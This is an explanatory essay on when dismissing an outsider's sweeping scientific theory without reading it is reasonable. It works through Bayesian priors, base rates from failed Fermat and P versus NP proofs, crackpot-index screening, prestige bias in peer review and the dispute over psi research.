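# Dismissing a new theory without examining it: when it is reasonable and what it costs

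## What does dismissing a theory unexamined mean?

To dismiss a theory unexamined is to set it aside without looking at its arguments, calculations and evidence. Scientists, editors and ordinary readers often do this with sweeping theories, which claim to replace or unify large parts of accepted science. Whether this is reasonable is both a question of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, and a question of how to spend limited time. People who object to the practice usually advise studying a theory's details before accepting or rejecting it.

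Suppose an outsider, someone with no training or standing in physics, emails a 200-page theory to a physicist they have never met. The theory is meant to replace both relativity, the accepted theory of space, time and gravity, and quantum mechanics, the accepted theory of atoms and particles. In a covering note, the outsider asks the physicist to read all of it before judging. Many physicists get mail like this. Discover's *Notes from Another Universe* describes a three-foot-wide cabinet in the Berkeley physics department where secretaries had filed hundreds of such submissions over some twenty years, including an explanation of relativity and quantum mechanics on six postcards. In telescoper.blog's *For Retired Engineers…* (2026), a cosmologist describes throwing out years of accumulated manuscripts before changing universities, but keeping one or two favourites, including one that had never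 made any sense to the cosmologist.

### Disbelieving, declining and warning others off

Dismissing a theory can mean believing it is false, declining to spend time on it, or telling other people, such as students or a journalist, to ignore it. A good reason for one of these can be a poor reason for another.

A physicist needs evidence to justify disbelieving a theory, and being too busy to read it is not evidence against it. But the evidence can come from outside the manuscript. A century of successful tests of relativity counts against a rival theory that contradicts the results, even if the physicist never reads the manuscript.

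Deciding not to read a theory requires only weighing the time it would take against what reading it would probably yield. The physicist Tom Murphy immediately discards most of the unsolicited ideas he receives because, as he explains in *Misunderstood Visionary?*, he has learned that looking for substance in them is a fruitless use of time. He also tells the senders that fitting the usual pattern does not make them wrong; it only raises red flags. He is defending his choice not to read, and very little of his defence concerns whether the ideas are true. Wolfram reports in *I Have a Theory Too* that most physicists either discard such theories or respond with derision. He has never felt that this was right, because he thinks there ought to be some way to put the senders' effort to constructive use. His complaint is about how scientists treat the senders, and a physicist could accept it while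 still thinking nearly all the theories are false.

Telling others to ignore the theory takes more justification, because they will rely on what she tells them and their circumstances may differ from hers. Her deadline is no reason for a colleague with a free month to skip the manuscript. Even if the theory is false, the colleague might have reason to read it, either to persuade the author or to understand how such theories arise. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl draws similar distinctions. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) describes being open-minded towards an argument as being willing to lose some confidence if every step seems compelling and one can find no flaw. A person can engage with an argument without that willingness. Fantl thinks such closed-minded engagement easily turns deceptive or condescending, while McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's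 The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that it can be fruitful. Giving a speaker a platform is a separate matter, and Fantl's case against inviting certain speakers to a campus depends on knowing that their words are both false and demeaning.

Real refusals often mix these justifications. 4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (2026) is an open letter from a former physicist, now a science journalist, to people who send in discoveries they made with AI's help. The writer declines to examine the work because they no longer follow the field closely enough to verify anything. They also give a reason for disbelief, which is that senders who cannot find the right recipient have probably not read the papers in the field, and so are more likely to have talked themselves into nonsense. The writer still directs senders to active researchers on their topic.

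### True, or worth investigating?

Whether a theory is true and whether it is worth investigating can have different answers, as Sarah Constantin's essay *What is bunk?* also points out. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan gave the distinction its standard form in 1977. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, which a scientist may do even while finding it less credible than its rivals.

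Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, gives examples of ideas that merit acceptance or further investigation but not both. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, other scientists had good grounds not to accept the proposal, because much of the research of the day favoured stomach acid as the cause. The proposal was still well worth investigating. The mathematician David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants solved a long-standing problem and so ended a research programme. Mathematicians could accept it fully and find little left to pursue. Researchers sometimes even study what they know to be false. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, mention the Ising model, a deliberately distorted picture of magnetism that physicists still think worth exploring.

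*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that deciding whether a theory is worth investigating requires a different test from deciding whether it is true. If a theory only needed a lower score on the same test, researchers would always pursue the best-established theories, which score highest, and never new ones. Other things have to count, including the resources that testing takes. Duerr and Fischer draw this point from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while testing each one consumes time, energy and money. On their account, a project deserves pursuit when its expected gain, which depends on the value of the possible results and the chance of reaching them, compares well with the resources it is likely to need. An improbable theory can therefore be worth investigating if testing it takes few resources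 and the possible results are very valuable, while a probable theory may not be if confirming it would teach researchers little.

These philosophers mostly have research projects in mind, which take months or years. Reading 200 pages takes days, and checking one equation may take minutes. The distinction also applies to the stranger's manuscript, but a theory that isn't worth a research project might still be worth examining for an hour.

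### Three readings of the standard advice

According to a well-known slogan for studying the details first, "contempt prior to investigation" is the principle that keeps a person in everlasting ignorance. People usually credit it to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, but StGeorge, in *The Survival of a Fitting Quotation*, searched Spencer's works and found nothing like it. The phrase goes back to the theologian William Paley, who in 1794 blamed "contempt prior to examination" for the refusal of educated Greeks and Romans to accept Christianity. In the Standard Ebooks text, Paley calls such contempt "extremely dangerous". By 1879 a reworded version had appeared on the title page of a book arguing that the Anglo-Saxons descend from the lost tribes of Israel. The earliest credit to Spencer that StGeorge found comes from two British homeopaths in 1931, and the book *Alcoholics Anonymous*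 then spread the line in more than twenty million copies. StGeorge concludes that it has survived mostly in writing that opposes established knowledge, though this history has no bearing on whether the advice is sound.

Scientific American's *Is how to engage with the crackpot at the scientific meeting an ethical question?* describes a norm among scientists that every idea, however odd, gets a fair hearing that includes rigorous criticism. The essay also says that scientists pick their battles in practice, and raises the question of whether a sensible refusal to argue with cranks could turn into avoiding colleagues whose strange ideas have some merit.

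"Study the details before you accept or reject" runs together three claims of very different strength.

The claim that a theory should be examined before it is accepted is easy to defend. Accepting a theory that replaces relativity and quantum mechanics means giving up many well-supported beliefs, and someone who did that without reading the theory would have no protection against the next manuscript, which replaces the same physics with something incompatible. The claim does need one amendment, because nearly everyone accepts relativity without having worked through its equations, trusting that competent people have. Acceptance requires that someone able to examine the theory has done so, and that the person accepting it has good reason to think so.

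**Examine before rejecting.** People disagree about whether a theory must be examined before it is rejected. One argument for the requirement is that the strongest evidence for a theory may well be inside it, in a calculation that comes out right, and someone who rejects the theory unread will never see that evidence. An argument against it is that evidence from elsewhere may already make the theory very improbable. Nobody thinks an engineer must study the drawings of each new perpetual motion machine before disbelieving in it. Fantl goes further and holds that a person who knows a conclusion is false may disregard even an argument in which they can find no flaw, which raises a well-known puzzle about knowledge and dogmatism. Part of the disagreement is over what "reject" means. It can mean giving a theory a very low probability for now or, much more strongly, resolving never to reconsider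 it. The requirement seems far more reasonable in the second case.

**Examine before holding any opinion.** This is the most demanding of the three, though it sounds the most modest. To decide whether to open the attachment, the physicist needs at least a rough estimate of the chance that it contains anything. Meanwhile, she keeps using relativity in her work. If "no opinion" means treating the theory as equally likely to be true or false, that is itself an opinion, and a very generous one. A defender can reply that suspending judgement differs from even odds. Some theorists of probability agree that a rational person may have no degree of belief in a claim, or only a vague range, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. But this shows only that having no opinion is permissible, not that having one is wrong.

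### Credence and Bayes's rule

More exact terms help with these disputes. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the credence a claim deserves before we consider a particular piece of evidence, and a posterior is the credence it deserves afterwards. The physicist's prior for the stranger's theory, before she reads it, can reflect everything she already knows about physics, so it need not be a blind guess.

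How far a piece of evidence should move her depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves everything as it was. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, combines the two. It is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false:

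posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick. A positive result therefore raises the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

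The complaint on 4 gravitons has the same form. If people with false theories write to the wrong expert more often than people with true ones, a misdirected email has a likelihood ratio below 1 and should lower the recipient's credence in the theory. The size of the drop depends on frequencies that nobody seems to have measured. The manuscript's contents are further evidence, with likelihood ratios of their own. In these terms, someone who disbelieves a theory unread relies on the prior and on outside evidence without collecting the evidence in the manuscript.

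The rule also shows why a prior of exactly zero is a mistake, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, imagines a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. Someone who gives this claim a prior of zero will still think it impossible after any number of correct predictions. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to keep zero for logical impossibilities "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Evidence can overcome a very small prior. If the odds of a theory start at one to a billion, nine independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 each would bring them to even.

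Philosophers dispute whether the rule has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from never landing heads to always landing heads. Their credence that the bias lies in some interval equals the length of the interval, so their credence that it is exactly one half is zero, which doesn't seem irrational. This exception gives the physicist little help, because it comes from dividing credence among infinitely many exact values, which she has not done. Even in the coin case, the person can learn from tosses that the coin is close to fair. The physicist could reasonably give zero credence to a self-contradictory theory, but she would have to read it to find the contradiction.

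A scientist who receives a stranger's theory by email can give it a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and delete the email without breaking any rule of probability. If an observatory later reported the effect the theory predicted, she would raise her estimate, while someone who had put the chance at zero would not. This difference matters in practice only if she can learn of such a result, which depends on someone else having looked for it.

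### Specialist, lay reader, institution

Who receives the manuscript matters too, because the same 200 pages cost different readers different amounts and tell them different things.

A specialist can sometimes examine a theory quickly. On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist, who credited the AI model GPT-6 Astra in the acknowledgements, published a paper claiming a quantum theory of gravity. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He was suspicious at once because the paper used canonical quantisation, a framework that turns the variables of a classical theory into quantum operators. The original attempt to do this for gravity had stalled in the 1980s. But he also looked over the paper, and found that it solved none of the big problems from that period. He rejected the theory after a short examination, and readers can check his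 reasons against the text.

Few people are specialists in this sense. According to 4 gravitons, only a small group of researchers could evaluate any given idea, and a former researcher may be unable to check results even in their old subfield. The physicist with the stranger's email may be no better able to evaluate most of its 200 pages. Fischer distinguishes an evaluative stance, which is a view about what would be good for a discipline or science as a whole to investigate, from a research directive, which is about what a particular person should work on, given their skills and situation. The physicist can consistently think that somebody should examine the theory without thinking that she should.

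A lay reader, someone who must form a view of the theory but cannot check its technical content, learns much less from reading it than a specialist does. Suppose a specialist would catch a fatal error in nine false theories out of ten, and a lay reader in one out of twenty. If neither finds an error in this theory, the specialist has evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of about 10. The lay reader's ratio is only about 1.05, after the same number of hours or more, so their failure to find an error is almost worthless as evidence. A lay reader can therefore easily justify declining to examine the theory, but disbelieving it has to rest on other evidence, such as what competent people think of it.

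Institutions such as journals, magazines, university departments and funding bodies receive submissions by the hundred and need a policy for all of them. Their refusals also have wider effects than one person's, because a journal that rejects a paper affects whether other people ever see it, while a researcher who deletes an email does not tell anyone else to ignore the theory. Some institutions rely on outside experts. According to 4 gravitons, a science journalist has to find an independent expert who will speak well of a result, and editors will not publish without one. Other institutions judge submissions themselves. In *Sorry, crackpots*, a Physics Today editor describes going through many letters from amateurs with startling new insights to find the good proposals, and reports that the magazine's most viewed print article of 2018 began as an unsolicited proposal. That article was by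 Natasha Holmes and Carl Wieman, two established physicists writing about how to teach introductory laboratory courses, so its success is a reason to open unsolicited mail but provides little evidence about outsiders with a replacement for relativity.

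## How likely is an outsider's sweeping theory to be true before anyone reads it?

The physicist with the stranger's manuscript needs a prior for a theory she hasn't read. She can set it by asking how often similar documents have been right. Statisticians call those documents a reference class, and the share of them that were right is the base rate.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the theories in the Berkeley physics department's cabinet were right. Mathematics has better records, because a claimed proof is usually either valid or not, and large prizes have drawn hundreds of claims to have solved the same few problems.

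### Fermat's Last Theorem and P versus NP

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to the history-of-mathematics website MacTutor, the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof on 27 June 1908, funded by Paul Wolfskehl's will. Times Higher Education's *Wiles plus Fermat equals a tidy sum* reports that over 620 people claimed to have a proof within a year. *Fermat History*, a study of how much mathematicians cared about the theorem, puts the number of false proofs published between 1908 and 1912 at more than a thousand. The people who sent in proofs included engineers, schoolteachers and clergymen, and the mathematician Felix Klein complained that none of them understood how serious the problem was. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, collected the prize in 1997. In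 *The Wolfskehl Prize*, Singh reports that the Academy was still receiving one or two letters a week at the time from people looking for a simpler proof that Fermat could have found himself.

P versus NP is the central open question of theoretical computer science. It asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected attempts to settle the question either way on *The P-versus-NP page*, which had 116 entries by September 2016. By his account, experts have thoroughly verified and accepted only one paper on the page, and it shows only that one approach will never work. The question is still open, so none of the 116 settled it.

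Those 116 entries are not all independent attempts, since several authors appear more than once. One of them claimed to prove in June 2015 that P equals NP, and in February 2016 that it doesn't. A few entries are claims of something weaker than a solution. Not all the entries are by outsiders, since the earliest came from a researcher at the University of Guelph.

### What 300 failures can show

The Paris Academy of Sciences had to deal with about 300 circle-squaring papers in the eighteenth century. For a record of that size with no successes, dividing successes by attempts gives a base rate of zero, and no later evidence could shift a prior of zero (Cromwell's rule).

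The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better method, now known as the rule of succession. It begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally credible, and then updates on the record using Bayes's rule. After s successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes the derivation is short. If the success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures each possible rate deserves a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average rate under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

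∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

For 300 failures this comes to 1 in 302, or about 0.33%.

The rule has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. When there are no real successes, the 1 in the numerator is the imaginary success. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting assumption, and someone who thought at the start that high success rates were very unlikely would get a lower figure.

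A statistician who dislikes the starting assumption can instead calculate which success rates would make 300 straight failures unlikely. If 1% of such theories were true, the probability of that record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make it even less likely, so the upper bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is close to 1%.

Neither method gives an estimate close to "one in a million". A run of 300 failures would have a probability of 97% if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and 99.97% if it were one in a million. The record therefore barely favours the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.03.

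In November 2008, when Woeginger's list had 43 entries, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *P = NP*, told readers to ignore any such paper. Forty-three failures alone would leave the next paper with about a 2% chance of being correct, and for a problem as important as P versus NP, that would be well worth a specialist's afternoon. Schneier's advice may still be right, but the list alone is not enough to support it.

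| Record with no successes | Failures | Chance for the next one (Laplace) | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P versus NP list in 2008 (Schneier) | 43 | 1 in 45 | 6.7% |
| P versus NP list in 2016 (Woeginger) | 116 | 1 in 118 | 2.5% |
| The worked example | 300 | 1 in 302 | 1.0% |
| Fermat proofs published 1908–1912 (*Fermat History*) | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 0.3% |
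| Record needed for "one in a million" | 999,998 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The table treats every entry as a separate attempt, so it makes the real records look somewhat more informative than they are.

An upper limit on the number of successes gives a rough estimate of the odds. In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll quotes a remark that real next Einsteins come along only once a century, while crackpots are far too common. The Berkeley cabinet held hundreds of submissions from about twenty years. If "hundreds" means 300, the department would receive 1,500 in a century. Even if the century's one revolutionary theory were among them, each submission would have only a 1 in 1,500 chance of being it. According to the same remark, a real next Einstein would more likely send the paper to a leading physics journal, which would publish it. That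 would make the rate for unsolicited mail even lower. From these very rough numbers, 1 in 1,000 seems a generous prior for the stranger's theory.

### Which documents are of the same kind?

Every estimate so far depends on the choice of reference class. Claimed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem include one success among thousands of failures, and those that use only school mathematics include none. Proofs by leading number theorists would have a much higher success rate, though still far from perfect. The proof that Wiles announced in June 1993 contained a serious error, and he needed more than a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to get around it. Ferdinand Lindemann became famous for proving in 1882 that π is transcendental, which showed that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible. Between 1901 and 1909 he published four attempted proofs of Fermat's theorem,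 all of them wrong according to *Fermat History*.

A narrow class resembles the case more closely, but it has fewer members, so its rate is less reliable. People can also choose a class to get the answer they want. Defenders of outsiders often point to Einstein, who was working in a patent office when he published special relativity. First Things' *Crackpots and the Einstein Myth*, by a physicist who has heard from dozens of would-be revolutionaries, replies that Einstein had a doctorate in physics and knew the latest research in detail. His theory also grew out of earlier physics and didn't sweep it away. On this view, Einstein's success isn't evidence about people without training.

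A fair reference class uses only features that people could have observed before they knew how the theory turned out. Einstein can be left out of the outsider class by this standard, and not just because he turned out to be right, since anyone could have seen in 1905 that he was a trained physicist who published in a leading journal. Where someone works is a poor feature for this purpose. In 2007, newspapers presented Garrett Lisi, who had a new theory of everything and no university job, as a surfer who did physics in his spare time, but he had a doctorate in the subject. The First Things writer thought little of Lisi's paper after a cursory reading, but whatever its merits, it belongs in a different class from the stranger's manuscript.

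How likely a theory is to succeed also depends on what counts as success. The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010), in *Can Amateurs Solve P=NP*, lists amateurs who made real contributions to mathematics. Oliver Heaviside, for example, invented a method in the 1880s for solving linear differential equations. It gave correct answers, but professional mathematicians objected to the liberties he took, and Thomas Bromwich found a sound justification for it only much later. Alfred Kempe's published proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, but an idea from it plays a key role in both proofs that mathematicians now accept. Computational Complexity's *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) describes its writer's former assumption that a paper claiming P equals NP would be wrong but might contain a way to speed up some known algorithm. Contributions like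 these are surely more common than successful revolutions. But an outsider with a sweeping theory is claiming a revolution, so the prior for that claim has to come from the record of revolutions.

### From one in a thousand to one in a million

If track records can't justify a prior below around one in a thousand, a lower one needs another basis, such as the theory's conflict with well-tested science. Carroll uses the example of a perpetual motion machine. Atomic physics and Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, determine how the machine's parts behave, and physicists can deduce conservation of energy from them. For the machine to work, those laws would also have to be wrong, despite all the experiments that support them, even though its inventor may claim to be challenging only conservation of energy.

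It would be a mistake to multiply the improbabilities of the broken laws as if the laws were unrelated. Conservation of energy follows from the others, so once they are wrong, its being wrong too is no further surprise. But because the laws are connected, the inventor can't give up one and keep the rest of physics, so the evidence for the rest of physics also counts against the machine. Since David Hume wrote about miracles in the eighteenth century, philosophers have argued over how strong such evidence can be.

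A sweeping theory also has to be right about many things at once. The probability that several claims are all true is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the others)

If a theory depends on ten claims, and each has a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. With twenty such claims, it is about 1 in a million. If each claim's chance is only 10%, the chance that all are true falls to 1 in a million with just six claims.

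But people easily count too many claims. General relativity predicts the drift in Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the slowing of clocks near heavy bodies. These predictions all follow from the same equations, so they don't count as three separate claims. A claim counts separately only if it could fail while the others held. Without opening the manuscript, the physicist can only roughly estimate how many such claims there are. A covering note about dark matter, consciousness and the masses of all known particles suggests more of them than a note about dark matter alone.

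She also has to avoid counting the same problems twice. Most theories in the Berkeley cabinet presumably failed because they contradicted tested physics and made many doubtful claims, so a base rate taken from them already reflects a typical amount of both. She should lower her prior further only to the extent that the stranger's theory is worse than typical on either count. If it needs ten more claims than the average submission, each with an even chance of being true, 1 in 1,000 becomes roughly one in a million. Anyone who quotes that figure should be able to explain where the extra factor of a thousand came from.

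### Outward signs

The covering letter or a glance at the first page can provide some evidence of whether a theory is true. *The Crackpot Index*, by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is a humorous scoring system for potentially revolutionary contributions to physics. Every theory starts at −5 points, and higher scores are worse. Each word in capital letters adds 5 points, naming something after yourself adds 20, and comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable predictions.

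Suppose a letter begins by saying that its author spent thirty years on the theory, stresses that the author worked alone, and compares the author to Einstein and Galileo. It scores 65 on Baez's index before anyone has seen an equation. A theory with ten logically inconsistent statements and no other faults scores only 25. The philosopher Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased to notice how few points Baez gives for inconsistency. The early version in NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) gave even fewer. These weights make some sense for quick screening, because a reader can spot a comparison with Galileo in seconds but may need hours to find a contradiction.

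Adding up points can fit Bayes's rule, because taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition. Each sign can then contribute a fixed number of points equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. This works only if the signs are independent of each other, both among true theories and among false ones, and in practice they tend to occur together. An author who mentions Galileo is more likely than most to allege a conspiracy as well, so the 40 points for the second sign add less information than the 40 for the first. Nobody seems to have checked Baez's weights against real theories.

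Signs can also count in a theory's favour. *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, which Chris Caldwell adapted from Baez's list for a mailing list about prime numbers, takes 5 points off the crackpot score for each refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics.

Most of Baez's items concern how authors present themselves, and a true theory could be presented vainly or with bad spelling. Carroll's checklist is more closely tied to whether a theory is likely to work. He asks "alternative scientists" to learn the basics of the field, confront the obvious objections, and present the discovery so clearly that anyone could use it to make predictions. He describes how a working cosmologist treats a paper that claims to do without dark matter. If the abstract conflicts with well-understood calculations, the cosmologist looks in the introduction for a paragraph explaining why those calculations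 don't apply. If there isn't one, the cosmologist discards the paper. This check takes a minute or two. A successful theory would have to resolve the conflict, and an author who doesn't know about it is unlikely to have done so.

Computational Complexity's *Debunking Proofs* (2009) applies the same test to P versus NP. Theorists have proved that several families of methods cannot show that P differs from NP, and they call these results barriers. The blogger thinks that any paper claiming to prove that P differs from NP would have to begin by explaining how it gets around them. The blogger also recalls a sender who made a good impression by claiming only that he might have a proof, and by writing reasonably well. His proof still failed, because his argument about one hard problem applied equally to a similar problem that computers solve easily, so it could not have shown that the first one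 was hard.

The October 2026 letter on 4 gravitons adds another sign, the author's choice of recipient. Its writer had published an article on Anthropic's science blog about applying AI to a serious physics problem. Readers responded with claims of their own AI-assisted breakthroughs, including work that journals had not accepted. Their choice of recipient suggested to the writer that they hadn't read the field's papers. The writer also suggests that people who want news coverage should first get a specialist excited about the work, then contact the journalist together. People with good results who take this advice will tend to contact journalists with a specialist, so those who do so alone will increasingly be people who convinced nobody or never asked.

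A letter sent to the wrong person is weaker evidence against a theory than it looks when the recipient already knows the sender is an outsider. Outsiders with true theories also lack contacts and may not know who works on what, so they will misdirect some of their letters too. The prior for outsiders' theories already partly accounts for this.

### A screening example

An invented example shows how much such signs can change the probability that a theory is true. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 sweeping theories from outsiders is true, and that warning signs of the kind Baez and Carroll describe appear in 95% of the false theories and 20% of the true ones. The signs then have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so a theory that shows them has about a 0.02% chance of being true, down from 0.1%. Their absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, so a theory without them has about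 a 1.6% chance.

The assumption that 95% of false theories show warning signs is now doubtful, because an author can ask a chatbot to fix the spelling, remove the capital letters and the complaints about Galileo, and set out the theory like a journal article. If the share falls to 50%, a text without warning signs has a likelihood ratio of only 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, which raises the probability that the theory is true from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The table shows the results for 100,000 theories, of which 100 are true.

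| Illustrative case | Theories in the pile | True ones among them | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present, before AI polish | 94,925 | 20 | 0.02% |
| No signs, before AI polish | 5,075 | 80 | 1.6% |
| Signs present, after AI polish | 49,970 | 20 | 0.04% |
| No signs, after AI polish | 50,030 | 80 | 0.16% |

Without screening, someone would have to read 1,000 texts for every true theory they find. Before AI polish, reading only the clean texts reduced that number to about 63. After AI polish, the number is about 625, so polished prose removes most of the benefit of screening.

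Even in the better case, a text with none of the signs is almost certainly false. It would have an even chance of being true only if fewer than one false theory in a thousand lacked the signs. In both cases, the screen also rejects 20 of the 100 true theories. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how valuable a true theory would be and how much reading the screen saves.

AI's exact effect on these percentages is unknown, but it probably differs a lot between signs. Misspelling Einstein's name, which scores 5 points on Baez's index, should nearly disappear. Carroll's test may hold up better, although a chatbot can easily write a paragraph that appears to answer an objection, so a reader now has to check whether the paragraph makes sense. A record of refereed papers in the field is much harder to produce on request. As the superficial signs become less useful, readers who want to screen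 will have to rely more on an author's record or on a short look at the content.

### Implausible ideas from experts

In *Crazy New Ideas*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2021) agrees that most ideas that sound implausible are bad and that people could safely dismiss them. He makes an exception when the person proposing the idea is both reasonable and an expert in a relevant field. Such a person knows how implausible the idea sounds and proposes it anyway, which suggests that they know something their listeners don't. Graham recommends asking them questions instead of telling them the idea will never work.

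Graham's claim can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose, again for illustration, that experts propose 90% of true sweeping theories and 5% of false ones. Expert authorship then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 1.8%. That is enough to justify looking at the theory, but not believing it. Jonathan Oppenheim gave the Stanford paper on quantum gravity this kind of look before rejecting it.

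The true ratio depends on how often experts propose implausible things that are false. Lindemann's four failed proofs and the academics on Woeginger's list show that they sometimes do. The blogger at Computational Complexity doesn't believe that anyone, however knowledgeable, could currently prove that P and NP are different. Graham expects that someone who bet on every implausible idea from a reasonable expert would come out ahead, but he doesn't count such ideas, and he limits the claim mostly to mathematics, engineering and the hard sciences.

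In his essay, he also calls dismissing an idea because of who proposed it the lowest form of dismissal, yet he treats implausibility as a sign of incompetence when an average person proposes the idea. I think his practical advice still holds if we separate choosing what to read from judging what we have read. A busy person can reasonably consider an author's expertise when choosing which manuscripts to open. Once they have opened one, they can judge the argument itself, and the author's name should matter much less.

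An experiment on peer review suggests that this separation is hard to achieve. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how an author's name affects the way reviewers treat the same text. They used a real manuscript by two of the experimenters, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. The pair submitted it to the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance, and the team invited some 3,300 researchers to review it. Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the experiment.

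The invitations named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. People who agree because of a famous name might also be kinder reviewers, so Huber and colleagues compared verdicts only among researchers whose invitation had named nobody. They randomly gave these researchers the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name, or no name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of those who saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

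The text was the same each time, so the author's name accounts for the difference. A reviewer could defend some of that difference on Bayesian grounds, because a distinguished record is evidence that the parts of a paper the reviewer can't check are sound. But an editor who wants a verdict on the text already knows who wrote it, and gains little if the reviewers weigh the name too.

The experiment used one manuscript in one field, and Inoua was a trained economist, so it didn't measure how reviewers treat outsiders. Other research on prestige has less uniform results. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers* compared 71 computer science conferences, without randomisation, and found that newcomers wrote a smaller share of a conference's papers when reviewers could see authors' names. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak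 evidence that an author's country and institution sway the reviewers of abstracts. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments on the subject are rare and often cover a single journal or conference, and an earlier survey of the literature found mixed results.

The physicist risks counting the stranger's obscurity twice. Her prior of 1 in 1,000 is low partly because the author is an outsider. If she then finds each step of the manuscript less convincing than she would if a colleague had written it, she lowers her credence again for the same reason. To avoid this, she could ask someone to remove the name and covering letter before she reads it.

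## Can established science make new evidence irrelevant?

Conflict with well-tested science can justify a far lower prior than any track record can. In 2019 the psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock went further and argued that psychic effects contradict established physics so completely that nobody needs to look at the experiments that seem to show them.

### The exchange over Cardeña's review

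Researchers use "psi" for supposed psychic effects such as telepathy (direct communication between minds), precognition (perceiving future events) and psychokinesis (influencing objects by thought). In 2018 Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University, reviewed the experiments on psi for American Psychologist, the main journal of the American Psychological Association. He drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and according to The Psychologist he covered over 750 studies. He concluded, according to a notice from Lund University, that the evidence provides "cumulative support for the reality of psi" and is comparable to the evidence for established phenomena in psychology.

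The same journal then published Reber and Alcock's *Searching for the Impossible* (2019), in which they argued that parapsychologists' claims cannot be true. They wrote that pigs cannot fly, so any data suggesting otherwise must come from weak methods, improper analysis or chance, and that the same is true of data suggesting psi. They summarised their argument in *Why Parapsychological Claims Cannot Be True*, an essay for the magazine Skeptical Inquirer, where they explained that they had not examined the data because "the data are irrelevant". The magazine's editor praised the essay as blunt and courageous.

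Cardeña (2019), in *The Data Are Irrelevant*, accused Reber and Alcock of setting up a Catch-22, since they concluded that parapsychology had produced no evidence while refusing to look at the evidence. American Psychologist rejected his commentary, partly because its editors didn't regard Reber and Alcock's paper as a rebuttal of his, so he published it in the Journal of Scientific Exploration, which specialises in anomalies. In Essentia Foundation's interview *The evidence for the most compelling psi phenomena* (2026), he still calls dismissing psi without looking at the data "as unscientific as you can get".

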